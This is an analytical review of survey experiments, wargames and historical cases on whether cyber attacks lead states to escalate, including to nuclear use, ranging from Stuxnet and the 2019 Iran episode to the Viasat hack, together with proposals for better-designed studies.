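Adding up the published counts across the three countries shows that between 10 and 11 percent of respondents chose to escalate, whether or not they had cyber options. A cyber incident at the start made equally little difference (10.5 percent against 10.3). With about 1,500 people in each group, an effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have been visible. This is good evidence that cyber incidents did not make respondents more willing to escalate. It is equally good evidence that cyber options did not make them less willing, which counts against Jensen and Valeriano's description of these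 options as "offramps".

The cyber options did change which proportional response people chose. Among those who chose a proportional response, the share who wanted a show of military force fell from 37 percent to 24 percent when cyber responses were available. Support for sanctions on individuals fell by the same amount. Adding options tends to draw people away from the existing ones, so the drop in support for force may not show that hacking replaces force in particular.

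Jensen and Valeriano found more support for their argument in a simulation with 400 people. Just over half were students in advanced politics classes, 100 were in the military and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. Participants received briefing packets modelled on those of the US National Security Council and gave their first reaction to the crisis. Each version of the packet went to 100 people, a few of whom were undecided.

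| Version of the crisis | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is hacking, cyber responses available | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| Rival is hacking, no cyber responses | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| Rival is not hacking, cyber responses available | 57 | 35 | 7 |
| Rival is not hacking, no cyber responses | 28 | 67 | 5 |

Having cyber options doubled the number of people who wanted to de-escalate, from 28 to 57, when the rival was not hacking, but made almost no difference when it was. In both cases, cyber options reduced the number who then picked actions more severe than average, from 48 to 29 when the rival was hacking and from 41 to 30 when it was not. However, the researchers had decided in advance how severe each cyber action was, and an opponent might rate them differently.

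Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) continued this work with an experimental wargame in *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*. The Institute for Defense Analyses' objection still applies to the survey and the 400-person simulation, because nobody had to decide how Purple would react to Green's response.

### Deaths, money and anger

Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an attack at once, to find which ones make Americans want a harsher response. Respondents generally preferred to answer a cyber attack with another, but wanted harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage rose. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory*, respondents treated losses of billions of dollars as seriously as several deaths. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individual hackers.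 The attacker's motive and the type of target mattered less.

Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks. Their results suggest that there is no firebreak and that restraint weakens gradually as the damage grows. The equivalence between money and lives also suggests that the public may not stay calm just because nobody has died.

Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tried to make the attack feel more real by showing 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel a professionally made television news report about an attack on a railway. In some versions a train derailed, killing seven passengers, and in others the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The report described the attack as either cyber or conventional, and said the attackers had not yet been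 identified. A control group saw no report.

People who thought the theft was a cyber attack supported retaliation less than those who thought it was conventional, but support was about equal for the cyber and conventional versions of the derailment. Anger explained part of the effect, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. The differences came mainly from British and Israeli respondents, and Americans wanted much the same retaliation whichever report they saw.

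This doesn't necessarily contradict Kreps and Schneider, who found a gap even when thousands died, because the two teams measured different things. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for air strikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues combined support for missile strikes and cyber strikes into one score. Two groups could have the same score even if one preferred missile strikes and the other preferred cyber strikes. The news report also described terrorism by an unknown group, and people may react differently to an attack by a rival government.

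The control group wanted as much retaliation as the people who saw reports of the fatal attacks. In a follow-up with 737 people, respondents who had seen no report tended to imagine an attack with many deaths. A poll that asks about "a cyber attack" without describing it may therefore overstate support for retaliating against the attacks that usually happen.

People may also stop seeing hacking as the mild option. *A fragile public preference for cyber strikes* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2021) describes two experiments with 2,585 people in the same three countries. Respondents normally preferred cyber strikes to conventional military ones, but those who had watched a report of a deadly cyber attack did not. The report had weakened their belief that cyber weapons are less lethal. If governments react in the same way, the release valve that Valeriano and Jensen describe would work for minor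 attacks but not after a deadly one.

### Doubt about the attacker

Cyber attacks may draw a milder response because people are less sure who is responsible, regardless of how they view cyber weapons. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) tested this in *Responding to Uncertainty* by varying the means and scale of an attack, how certain the government was of the culprit, and how long it took to find out. Covertness, meaning uncertain or slow attribution, had the largest effect on support for retaliation. It also reduced support for retaliating against physical attacks.

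If this is right, the firebreak depends largely on uncertainty about who attacked, and it would be much weaker when investigators quickly and confidently trace a cyber attack to a rival. Better attribution, which most governments want for deterrence, would then increase the pressure to retaliate.

Hedgecock and Sukin also found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Leal and Musgrave's results. Both findings could hold if people want some response to almost any attack but a harsher one as the damage grows.

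*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a study of 2,025 Americans, also links uncertain attribution to lower support for retaliation, but the effect depended on which country was suspected and on the respondent's political party. Kreps and Das (2017) found more support for retaliation when both US parties agreed on who was responsible. The same evidence from investigators could therefore lead to more or less public support for retaliation, depending on whether politicians accept it.

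A denial can matter even if hardly anyone believes it. In the experiments in *Denying the Obvious*, people were less inclined to escalate when an attacker denied an obvious act than when it admitted one. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect, so the question is still open.

Most of these experiments describe destruction, although most recorded cyber operations are espionage. One exception concerns the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence got into US government networks through a software company's updates. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, in The National Interest, reports that half of the American women surveyed supported sanctions, 27 percent a cyber attack and 13 percent a physical response. Only 48 percent of Americans had seen at least some news about the hack. That may explain some of the restraint and suggests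 that support for retaliation could rise if a theft received constant coverage.

### The West Point cadets

*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) argues that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less severe. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom will become army officers. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that killed or injured four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either cyber or armed, and it came from the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. The cadets could choose physical force, a cyber operation or sanctions, against either the insurgents or a state, or they could denounce the attack or do nothing.

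After a cyber attack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose a response that Sukin and Hedgecock count as escalation, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Much of this difference comes from their definition, so it is weaker evidence against the case for restraint than it looks. They count a response as escalation if it moves from cyber to physical means, or from a proxy group to the state behind it. Bombing the insurgents therefore counts as escalation after a cyber attack but as a proportional response after an armed attack, even though the casualties are the same. For cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army, no response could count as escalation.

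Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the results with random choice. For the group sponsored by Iran, random choices would have produced escalation 43 percent of the time after a cyber attack and 29 percent after an armed one. The cadets actually escalated 54 and 9 percent of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. But this comparison doesn't solve the problem, because a cadet who always wanted to bomb the insurgents would still count as escalating after a cyber attack and not after an armed one.

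A simpler measure is the share of cadets who chose physical force. Sukin and Hedgecock don't report this comparison directly, but their regression results imply it. A cyber attack raised the share choosing any military response, physical or cyber, by about 6 percentage points and the share choosing a cyber response by about 32, so the share choosing physical force must have fallen by about 27 points. By this measure, the results support Kreps and Schneider's finding, and the evidence better supports calling the cadets' responses "milder" than "more likely to escalate".

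Still, a third of the cadets would have answered a cyber attack with physical force, crossing the firebreak between the two. Only 12 percent chose a cyber response to an armed attack, which is weak support for the idea that people attacked with weapons will readily settle for hacking back.

The cadets were less willing to attack Iran when it acted through a proxy. When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 percent of them wanted to attack Iran physically. When an insurgent group sponsored by Iran was responsible, 7 percent did, although 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. One wrote that attacking the insurgents would get the point across "in the safest manner". States that hack through nominally private groups may gain the same protection.

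### From respondents to governments

Members of the public don't decide how a state retaliates, but Ryan Shandler, who worked on several of these experiments, argues in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that their views matter because voters won't support retaliation for every attack. Other research suggests that public support can encourage governments to fight and that opposition can restrain them. The argument is reasonable for a blackout that everyone notices, but weak for an intrusion into a nuclear command network, which a government would probably keep secret.

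Leaders and their advisers may also think differently from the public. Sukin and Hedgecock cite work by Jost and colleagues showing that cadets, like military officers in general, are more willing to use force than civilians. Public surveys could therefore understate how strong a response military advisers would recommend. In Jensen and Valeriano's simulation, however, only 5 percent of participants chose to escalate, about half the share in their survey of ordinary Americans. But the simulation included only 40 government officials, and the two groups did not receive identical materials.

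Some evidence suggests that leaders and the public at least judge weapons in a similar way. Sukin and Hedgecock describe a study by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which political elites in the United States, Singapore and India rated more visible and physically present actions as more intense. This is consistent with the firebreak existing for elites too, but it doesn't show how many of them would cross it.

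Respondents also answer alone, in safety and without a deadline. Shandler and colleagues partly address this objection with video news reports, which made people measurably angrier, and anger increased support for retaliation. If written scenarios provoke less anger than real attacks, experiments that use them probably understate that support. But watching a video doesn't recreate the pressure of having to decide within an hour whether a missile warning is false. Wargames such as the one in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* come closer to real conditions, because players have to argue over a nuclear crisis.

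The samples are also narrow, since nearly all the respondents were American, British or Israeli. The Russians in Jensen and Valeriano's survey are the main exception, and they were the most likely to choose escalation. None of these surveys covers the Chinese public, let alone Chinese officials, so they are very weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American cyber attack.

### An experiment that could settle more

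A better experiment would test the three positions against each other. Respondents would read about a cyber or physical attack, in a calm year or an acute crisis, on an ordinary military network or one that also carried nuclear warnings. The damage and the certainty of attribution would stay the same. If respondents favoured less retaliation for the cyber attack in every version, that would support Borghard and Lonergan's view. If that difference disappeared in the crisis, the result would favour Healey and Jervis, and if it disappeared only for the nuclear network, Acton. Researchers could add a version in which the attacker copied an AI model's weights and damaged nothing.

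Researchers should record whether people choose physical force, whatever the original attack was, so that the result doesn't depend on how they define escalation. They should then show each response to a new group of respondents playing the attacker's government and ask what it would do next. Repeating this several times would show whether the responses grew or shrank, which Healey and Singh call gain. It would also answer the main objection to Jensen and Valeriano's work, because respondents on the other side would have to interpret the supposedly calming cyber response.

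Officials are hard to recruit, but the experiment would need few of them to check the largest effects. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the cadets' 27 points, researchers would need about 50 people for each version. To detect a rise in escalation from 10 to 15 percent, they would need nearly 700 for each. A few hundred serving officials from several countries, including China, could therefore show whether the firebreak exists among people who advise on real decisions. Researchers would have to survey the public to measure the smaller effects.

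## What players do in wargames

Between 2011 and 2016, the US Naval War College ran six large wargames in which American officials had to manage an international crisis that grew into armed conflict. Each game had 150 to 200 players, who could use diplomacy, economic pressure, military force or cyber operations. Schneider compared the six games in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* and found that no American team retaliated for a cyber attack.

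### Restraint at the Naval War College

The opponents' cyber attacks were large, and some had "nuclear effects" in allied countries. The organisers told players who was responsible, so doubt about the attacker's identity can't explain the players' restraint. Such doubt had the largest effect in Hedgecock and Sukin's survey experiment. One player said cyber is "different psychologically".

Players also hesitated to launch cyber attacks themselves. In five of the six games, they did so only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to hack the other side. Many feared that a cyber attack could "lead to nuclear war".

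The players therefore thought cyber attacks were too dangerous to launch but not serious enough to retaliate against. Their failure to retaliate supports the Lonergans' case. Their reluctance to attack suggests that they expected opponents to be less restrained than they were. Healey and Jervis would worry that such restraint invites attacks.

Schneider offers several explanations for this restraint. The United States may be able to ignore cyber attacks because it is so much stronger in other ways. American officials may also have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber weapons, since the command in charge of US nuclear forces was long responsible for cyber operations too. Or people may not react to a virtual attack as they do to a physical one. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, she suggests that tracing a failure back to its cause creates emotional distance.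 Other countries' leaders should show similar restraint if emotional distance is the reason, but they may not if the reason is American strength.

The six games can't show which explanation is correct. Gomez and Whyte (2020) point out in *Cyber Wargaming* that the college did not design them as experiments, and that the players' restraint matched official US policy at the time. The officials may have been doing what their departments expected of them. US policy became more aggressive in 2018, so the same games might go differently now.

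In the one game where players used cyber attacks early, an unusually risk-tolerant leader hacked civilian and military targets and then began a large conventional offensive. One game is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that escalation can depend heavily on who is in charge. More recent games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had US policymakers respond to a simulated deadly cyber attack on their own country. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. This makes it harder to treat the restraint in earlier games as a rule.

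### A way into the rival's nuclear command

Schneider later designed a wargame as an experiment with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer of the Naval War College. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports the choices of 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state or defence minister. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and roughly one in six was a nuclear expert.

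In the first scenario, "Other State", a neighbouring nuclear power of equal strength, stirs up an uprising in a region of Our State and declares that it now rules there. It says it will defend the territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan and chose from sixteen actions, and players then explained their reasons in individual surveys.

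The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a cyber vulnerability, both, or neither. The exploit would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The vulnerability meant that Other State had the same kind of exploit against the team. The two descriptions used nearly identical wording, so a purely logical player would have trusted the exploit about as much as they feared the vulnerability.

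| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as often | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

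Most teams were cautious in the first scenario. They relied on diplomacy and sanctions and moved forces into defensive positions, and many wrote that they wanted to return to the status quo. After the invasion, 85 percent ordered air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 37 percent sent troops into Other State's territory. Nine percent used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams had an exploit.

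Teams in the first scenario also hacked more than one would expect from the earlier Naval War College games. Forty percent launched cyber attacks on military targets, while 33 percent put nuclear forces on alert. Schneider had found the opposite preference among American officials. The later players may have been more used to the idea of cyber operations. They also chose from a list of actions and had no live opponent to fear.

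### Confidence was more dangerous than fear

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons first, and in the second scenario they were the least likely to go on nuclear alert. Acton's account of crisis instability implies that they should have been the most tempted to strike first, because they had reason to think that Other State could disable their arsenal at any moment. Sixty percent of their players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more careful with nuclear weapons. One team wrote that it had to avoid nuclear war because Other State could get into its command system and it couldn't get into Other State's.

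The exploit had the opposite effect. Most players who used it said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack, and many considered it less escalatory than other options because it was covert. But some plans went much further, including one team's proposal to hack the command system, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

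In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use hacking alone, 19 planned to combine it with other means such as air strikes, and four planned physical attacks without hacking. None of those four had been given an exploit. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's concern that a secret exploit would encourage a state to press its advantage. A plan to bomb a rival's nuclear weapons is also very likely to alarm that rival, even if the team never intends to use nuclear weapons itself.

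Players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. A little over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their second plan, and some built the whole plan around it. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although their instructions said it was unclear how to fix it. The researchers call this overconfidence. The game itself may have partly caused it by giving players the idea, because every team received a sheet about access to the rival's nuclear command, even if the sheet said there was none.

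Mutual vulnerability deterred teams less when the stakes were higher. In the first, calmer scenario, teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that weren't. In the second, they used it slightly more often than the other teams. Some explained that they had to assume their own system was compromised and wanted to delay a nuclear attack. This is some of the best evidence for Healey and Jervis's argument that restraint can reverse when war looks likely. The comparison is imperfect because all the teams played the calmer scenario first and some had saved the exploit for later.

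The wargames gave more support to Acton's other warning, that a government might loosen control of its weapons to make sure it could still launch them. Several vulnerable teams planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the decision. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyber attack that killed nobody could have led to a nuclear launch. The team planned to tell Other State about this authorisation.

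These teams were trying to deter an attack, and such an announcement might work. But it would also make a misunderstanding far more dangerous. If the command system failed for an ordinary technical reason, a junior officer would have to decide whether the failure was an attack. The vulnerability didn't make anyone fire first in the game, but it led some teams to adopt arrangements that might lead someone to fire by mistake.

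### How much 115 teams can show

If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each condition had about 29. About six teams with only an exploit (21 percent) and about three with both an exploit and a vulnerability (11 percent) would then have used nuclear weapons. If having an exploit made no difference, the probability that all nine would be in the two exploit conditions would be about one in 700, so the main finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

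Other differences are much less certain. A split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance almost half the time, so the study doesn't show that an exploit is more dangerous when a team has no vulnerability of its own. In the first scenario, the 12-point difference in nuclear alerts between teams with and without an exploit would occur by chance about one time in six.

The finding that vulnerability doesn't cause first use also has limits. With no cases among about 29 teams, the true rate could still be as high as 10 percent, by the same calculation used earlier for cyber incidents. Acton doesn't claim that most threatened governments would use nuclear weapons first. If one in twenty did, that would be a terrible risk, and a study of this size would still have about a 23 percent chance of finding no cases.

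The exploit was also far more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The researchers say such a capability is improbable unless a state has built a highly centralised command system with few backups. They chose an extreme version on purpose, reasoning that if it had no effect, weaker exploits would have none either. But it did have an effect, and nobody knows how much of that effect would remain with an exploit that might only delay a launch by an hour.

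Because the vulnerability was so extreme, the game may also have missed the situation in which fear is most dangerous. Some players said they held back because they doubted their weapons would work at all. A leader who believes the weapons are already useless has no reason to hurry, but one who believes they will work today and fail tomorrow might rush to use them.

The wargame also did not test Acton's three ways to misread an intrusion, because players knew exactly what Other State's exploit would do and who had it. A real government might find unfamiliar malware and have to guess. Game designers find it hard to get such details right. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) attributes many of the problems of cyber wargames to how quickly the technology changes and how few people know more than one part of it.

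The most important limitation is that no live opponent responded. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, note that what players did in the first scenario had no effect on the second. The game recorded how teams would begin a confrontation, but couldn't show whether a nuclear alert by one side would lead to an alert by the other. Schneider and her co-researchers answer that many teams planned ahead, with instructions for what to do if Other State took a particular step. Those plans show that the players were thinking about later moves, but they contain only guesses about how an opponent would react.

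An exploit-only team that disabled Other State's nuclear command and bombed its missiles may have thought it was making the crisis safer. Without a live opponent, it couldn't find out whether Other State would surrender or fire its surviving weapons, or whether it had already delegated launch authority. Players with an exploit chose riskier plans, but the study can't show how many of those plans would have ended in nuclear war.

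Discussion within the team seems to have prevented some nuclear use. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. Another wanted to hack Other State's command system and then launch a nuclear attack, but the team refused. If a country's leader can order a launch alone, advisers may not be able to stop it.

### When a survey and a game disagree

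Wargames would be more convincing if researchers could check their results against other methods. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) tried this in *Evidence of the unthinkable* with a different question: whether countries would be more likely to use nuclear weapons if they had smaller or more specialised ones, such as low-yield weapons that destroy less of the surrounding area. They tested this with SIGNAL, an online game, and a survey experiment with 208 people.

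In SIGNAL, three people each run an imaginary country for up to five rounds and compete for the highest score by building towns, collecting resources and holding territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In each round, players signal what they might do, sometimes as a bluff, and then choose which actions to carry out. The nuclear countries had only large nuclear weapons in 209 of the 425 games, and had smaller ones as well in the other 216.

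Reddie and Goldblum's regression results imply the following rates of nuclear use.

| | Large nuclear weapons only | Smaller ones as well |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents recommending nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Games in which a player used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| The same, leaving out the final round | 61% | 66% |

The smaller weapons almost doubled support for nuclear use in the survey but made no clear difference in the game. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the ranges of effects compatible with the two results don't overlap. Survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and the effect was weaker when Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents who ranked nuclear use near the top of their list. The smaller weapons may have made a nuclear attack seem acceptable without making it many people's first choice. Players in the game also faced opponents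 who could retaliate.

SIGNAL varied players' nuclear weapons rather than cyber operations, so it can't show whether hacking leads to escalation. But it raises doubts about the survey experiments on cyber attacks. Kreps and Schneider's firebreak, for example, might be weaker or stronger among people who had to face the opponent's reply.

The results of a wargame also depend heavily on its design. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games, but only 9 percent of teams did in the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. SIGNAL players, recruited from places including an online labour market and a university laboratory, acted alone and played for points. The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were mostly experienced professionals who had to agree on a plan and justify it. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons.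 Comparing two versions of the same game is safer because the format affects both, but the SIGNAL results show that even such a comparison can give a different result in another format.

Experience probably explains less of the gap than one might think. Schneider told The Record that cyber experts, nuclear experts and other players handle crises very similarly, although cyber experts give more detailed instructions. In SIGNAL, games with more players from national security jobs were no more likely to involve nuclear weapons overall, but they were more likely to involve large ones.

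Games seem to hold people's attention better than surveys. When Schneider and her co-researchers gave the same scenario to online wargame players and survey respondents, 97.5 percent of the players correctly answered questions about it, compared with 73 percent of the respondents. Attentive players won't necessarily act as a president would, but we can't learn much about how to handle a crisis from respondents who have misunderstood it.

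### Watching an attacker change plans

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, built a game called Tantalus to observe the attacks that players consider and then reject, which incident datasets miss. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports the results from 394 games with 1,090 players.

In each turn, a player first chooses an action, such as a cyber attack. The player then sees the other players' threats and, if one applies to the planned action, can change the action before it takes effect. Because the player chooses before seeing the threats, researchers can distinguish a player who cancels an attack after a threat from one who never planned an attack.

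Players planning a cyber attack were just as likely to back down as those planning a conventional one. Threats to retaliate by hacking worked less well than nuclear threats. Players also made far fewer threats to deter cyber attacks than to deter physical ones, even though the threats would have worked about equally well. Booth and Reddie think players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and they recommend that governments try harder to deter cyber attacks.

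This is some evidence that attackers' caution explains part of the calm in the historical record. If so, the calm depends on governments continuing to believe their rivals would respond. The Naval War College players, who never retaliated for a cyber attack, would have given an opponent little reason to believe that.

The policy recommendation needs more evidence. Tantalus shows whether a threat stops an attack, but a government also has to consider what happens when a threat fails. A government that has promised to retaliate must do so or look weak, and secrecy no longer does much to help its leaders ignore the attack. More threats could therefore reduce the number of cyber attacks but make the response to the remaining ones more dangerous.

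### Players from other countries

Almost a third of the players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* came from outside the United States. They included naval officers in Norway and Argentina and a group of Indian and Pakistani experts in Thailand, who played only the first scenario. The researchers list more than thirty other nationalities, but not Chinese or Russian, and they leave open how players from different cultures might act. The results therefore don't show whether Chinese or Russian officials would trust an exploit as readily as these players did.

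A fair comparison between countries would also be hard to run. If the game names real states, players may act out what they think Beijing or Washington is like. Removing the names doesn't entirely solve this. Reddie and colleagues found that SIGNAL players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. In the nuclear command game, 59 percent of players said they thought of a particular country, although they didn't agree on which one.

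Researchers could give Chinese, Russian and American officials the same briefing in their own languages, with the same invented states, and have them play against compatriots and against foreigners. If American teams ignored cyber attacks and Chinese teams didn't, that would support Schneider's suggestion that the restraint is specific to Americans. If each group was restrained with compatriots but not with foreigners, the cause would be mistrust between the groups rather than a national style of decision-making.

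### A better game

The most useful next game would have a live team on each side and at least five or six moves. One team would have a way into the other's nuclear command system. The game would be run in three versions, in which the other team knew nothing about the intrusion, knew exactly what it could do, or found unexplained malware halfway through the crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay would expect the most danger when the victim knew nothing, and Acton when it found malware it couldn't interpret. In a fourth version, the first team would bomb a warning radar instead. If the Lonergans are right that cyber operations are less dangerous than other attacks on the same target, this version should be the most dangerous of the four.

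Researchers could borrow the turn structure of Tantalus and ask the victim's team to write down its next move, then let the team change that move after learning of the malware. If the team had planned to negotiate but now put its nuclear forces on alert, the researchers would know that the discovery caused the change. They should also vary what the exploit can do, from copying messages to blocking a launch, to find out how much the existing results depend on an unrealistically powerful weapon.

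Such a game would need many more players. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between nuclear-use rates of 21 and 11 percent, researchers would need about 210 teams in each version, or more than 1,000 people. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of vulnerable teams would fire first, they would need about 150 such teams, and none of them could fire first. As with the survey experiments, a small group of officials could play the same game as a check.

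AI models would be cheaper than human players, but Schneider warned in The Record that language models can mostly answer as people do and still sometimes use nuclear weapons early in a conflict. Newer models may do better. Even so, matching human players on average isn't enough when the outcome being studied is rare, because a few choices that people wouldn't make could account for all the nuclear use in the results.

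Even a large game with officials on both sides wouldn't prove that leaders would act the same way in a real crisis. The best check would be to replay a real one, such as the false alarm over Iraq in 1998. Researchers could give players the evidence that American officials had, with the names and dates changed, and see how many blamed the wrong country and how they responded. If a game couldn't reproduce how officials behaved in several cases where we know what happened, its results for a nuclear crisis would deserve much less weight.

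## What states did after the most serious cyber attacks

Several governments have suffered cyber attacks serious enough to test the three positions against real events rather than games or surveys. Historians do not have the victims' internal records, so they have to infer the reasons for restraint from what each government knew, what else it could have done, and what happened next.

### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and the American banks

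Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's engineers didn't know why the machines were failing. A Belarusian security company found the malware in June 2010, and that November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had damaged some centrifuges. Iranian officials suspected the United States and Israel, but the New York Times didn't publish a detailed account of a joint operation until June 2012.

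Iran replaced the centrifuges and did not use force. In August 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, and from September hackers flooded American banks with traffic for months. A 2013 US National Security Agency memo leaked by Edward Snowden describes the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. Lonergan describes them as a response to sanctions, and Iran may have been responding to both. In discussing the Aramco attack, the memo mentions a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012. If Stuxnet provoked the Aramco attack, Iran retaliated more than two years after Stuxnet was discovered, far outside the one-year limit in Valeriano and Jensen's retaliation figures.

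The United States also held back. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the White House had considered hacking into the network in Iran behind the bank attacks, rejected the idea as too provocative, and asked more than 100 countries to help block the traffic. In 2016 the United States indicted seven Iranians. The Post's report is rare evidence of what officials considered, and it shows them avoiding escalation even within cyberspace.

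Slow attribution may have held Iran back in 2010, but Iran still didn't use force after the operation became public. It had good reason to fear a war with the United States. When Israel and the United States bombed the same site, Natanz, in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. That suggests the method of attack affected Iran's response, but the 2025 attacks also did far more damage, hit many other places and killed senior commanders. Some states have also held back even after bombing, as Iraq did when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and Syria did in 2007.

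Iran also showed restraint after an attack with obvious physical effects. In June 2022 Predatory Sparrow, a supposedly pro-Israel hacking group, damaged three Iranian steel companies. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group said it had warned the emergency services and avoided casualties. Iran's record up to 2022 fits both the Lonergans' claim that hacking rarely leads to the use of force and Healey and Jervis's claim that cyber attacks lead to more cyber attacks.

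### The air strikes that Trump called off

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump ordered air strikes on three sites and then cancelled them, saying a general had told him that about 150 people would die. US Cyber Command went ahead with attacks on computers that controlled Iranian missiles and on a database that Iran used to track shipping. American newspapers reported the operation within days, and on 24 June an Iranian minister said that American cyber attacks had failed.

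Iran therefore knew quickly who was responsible. According to Healey, its supreme leader blocked any large, direct retaliation and kept the response within cyberspace. Even if the cyber operation offered a way to de-escalate, the wider confrontation continued. In September the United States blamed Iran for a drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants. In December a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq, and the United States bombed the militia it held responsible. In January the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at American bases.

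This is still the best evidence for the pressure-release argument. But Trump said he cancelled the strikes because of the expected death toll, and he might have cancelled them even without a cyber option. Iran's restraint could reflect the limited damage or fear of a stronger opponent, but not slow attribution.

The case was also riskier than the term "offramp" implies. Disabling missile controls left Iran more exposed to an air attack, so if Iranian commanders had noticed the failure before hearing that Trump had cancelled the strikes, they would have had good reason to think one was coming. Acton describes the same misreading in a nuclear setting.

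### Bombing the hackers

On 5 May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked. The Israeli military knew who the hackers were and said it had stopped their cyber operation before the strike. Hamas could do little in reply beyond the rocket fire already under way, and a ceasefire took effect the next day.

Israel used force against hackers, but the strike is weak evidence about peacetime relations between states. Militants had fired nearly 700 rockets in two days, and Israel had already struck more than 300 targets, so bombing one more building added little to the risk. Israel also didn't face the dangers that make a state hesitate before bombing another state. The strike may not even have been a response to the hacking, since the military could have put the building on its target list earlier. Because Israel had already abandoned restraint for other reasons, the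 case doesn't clearly favour any of the three positions.

On 4 March 2026, days into its war with Iran, Israel struck a compound in Tehran that it said housed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters. RANE (2026) reports that Israeli officials wanted to weaken Iran's ability to hack and to coordinate attacks. The compound allegedly also housed the headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards (Miller, *Israel says it knocked out Iran's cyber warfare headquarters*), so Israel had other reasons to hit it. After this strike, the claim that no state has ever used force against another state's hackers can hold only outside a war.

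### Russia, Ukraine and NATO

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems in Ukraine and other parts of Europe. The attack cut remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member. Western governments suspected Russia immediately but did not formally blame it until 10 May. By then they had imposed sanctions and sent weapons because of the invasion, and they did not respond to the hack with force.

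Two weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Healey described how hacking could bring Russia and NATO into direct conflict. Russia, having lost its stake in the Western economy, might attack Western banks or gas terminals in response to sanctions. Or Western hackers might disrupt Russian military networks to protect civilians, and Putin might take this as proof that NATO had joined the war. Something close to the second scenario happened, since General Nakasone said in June 2022 that the United States had conducted offensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine, though he gave no details. Russia is not known to have responded to them with force against NATO.

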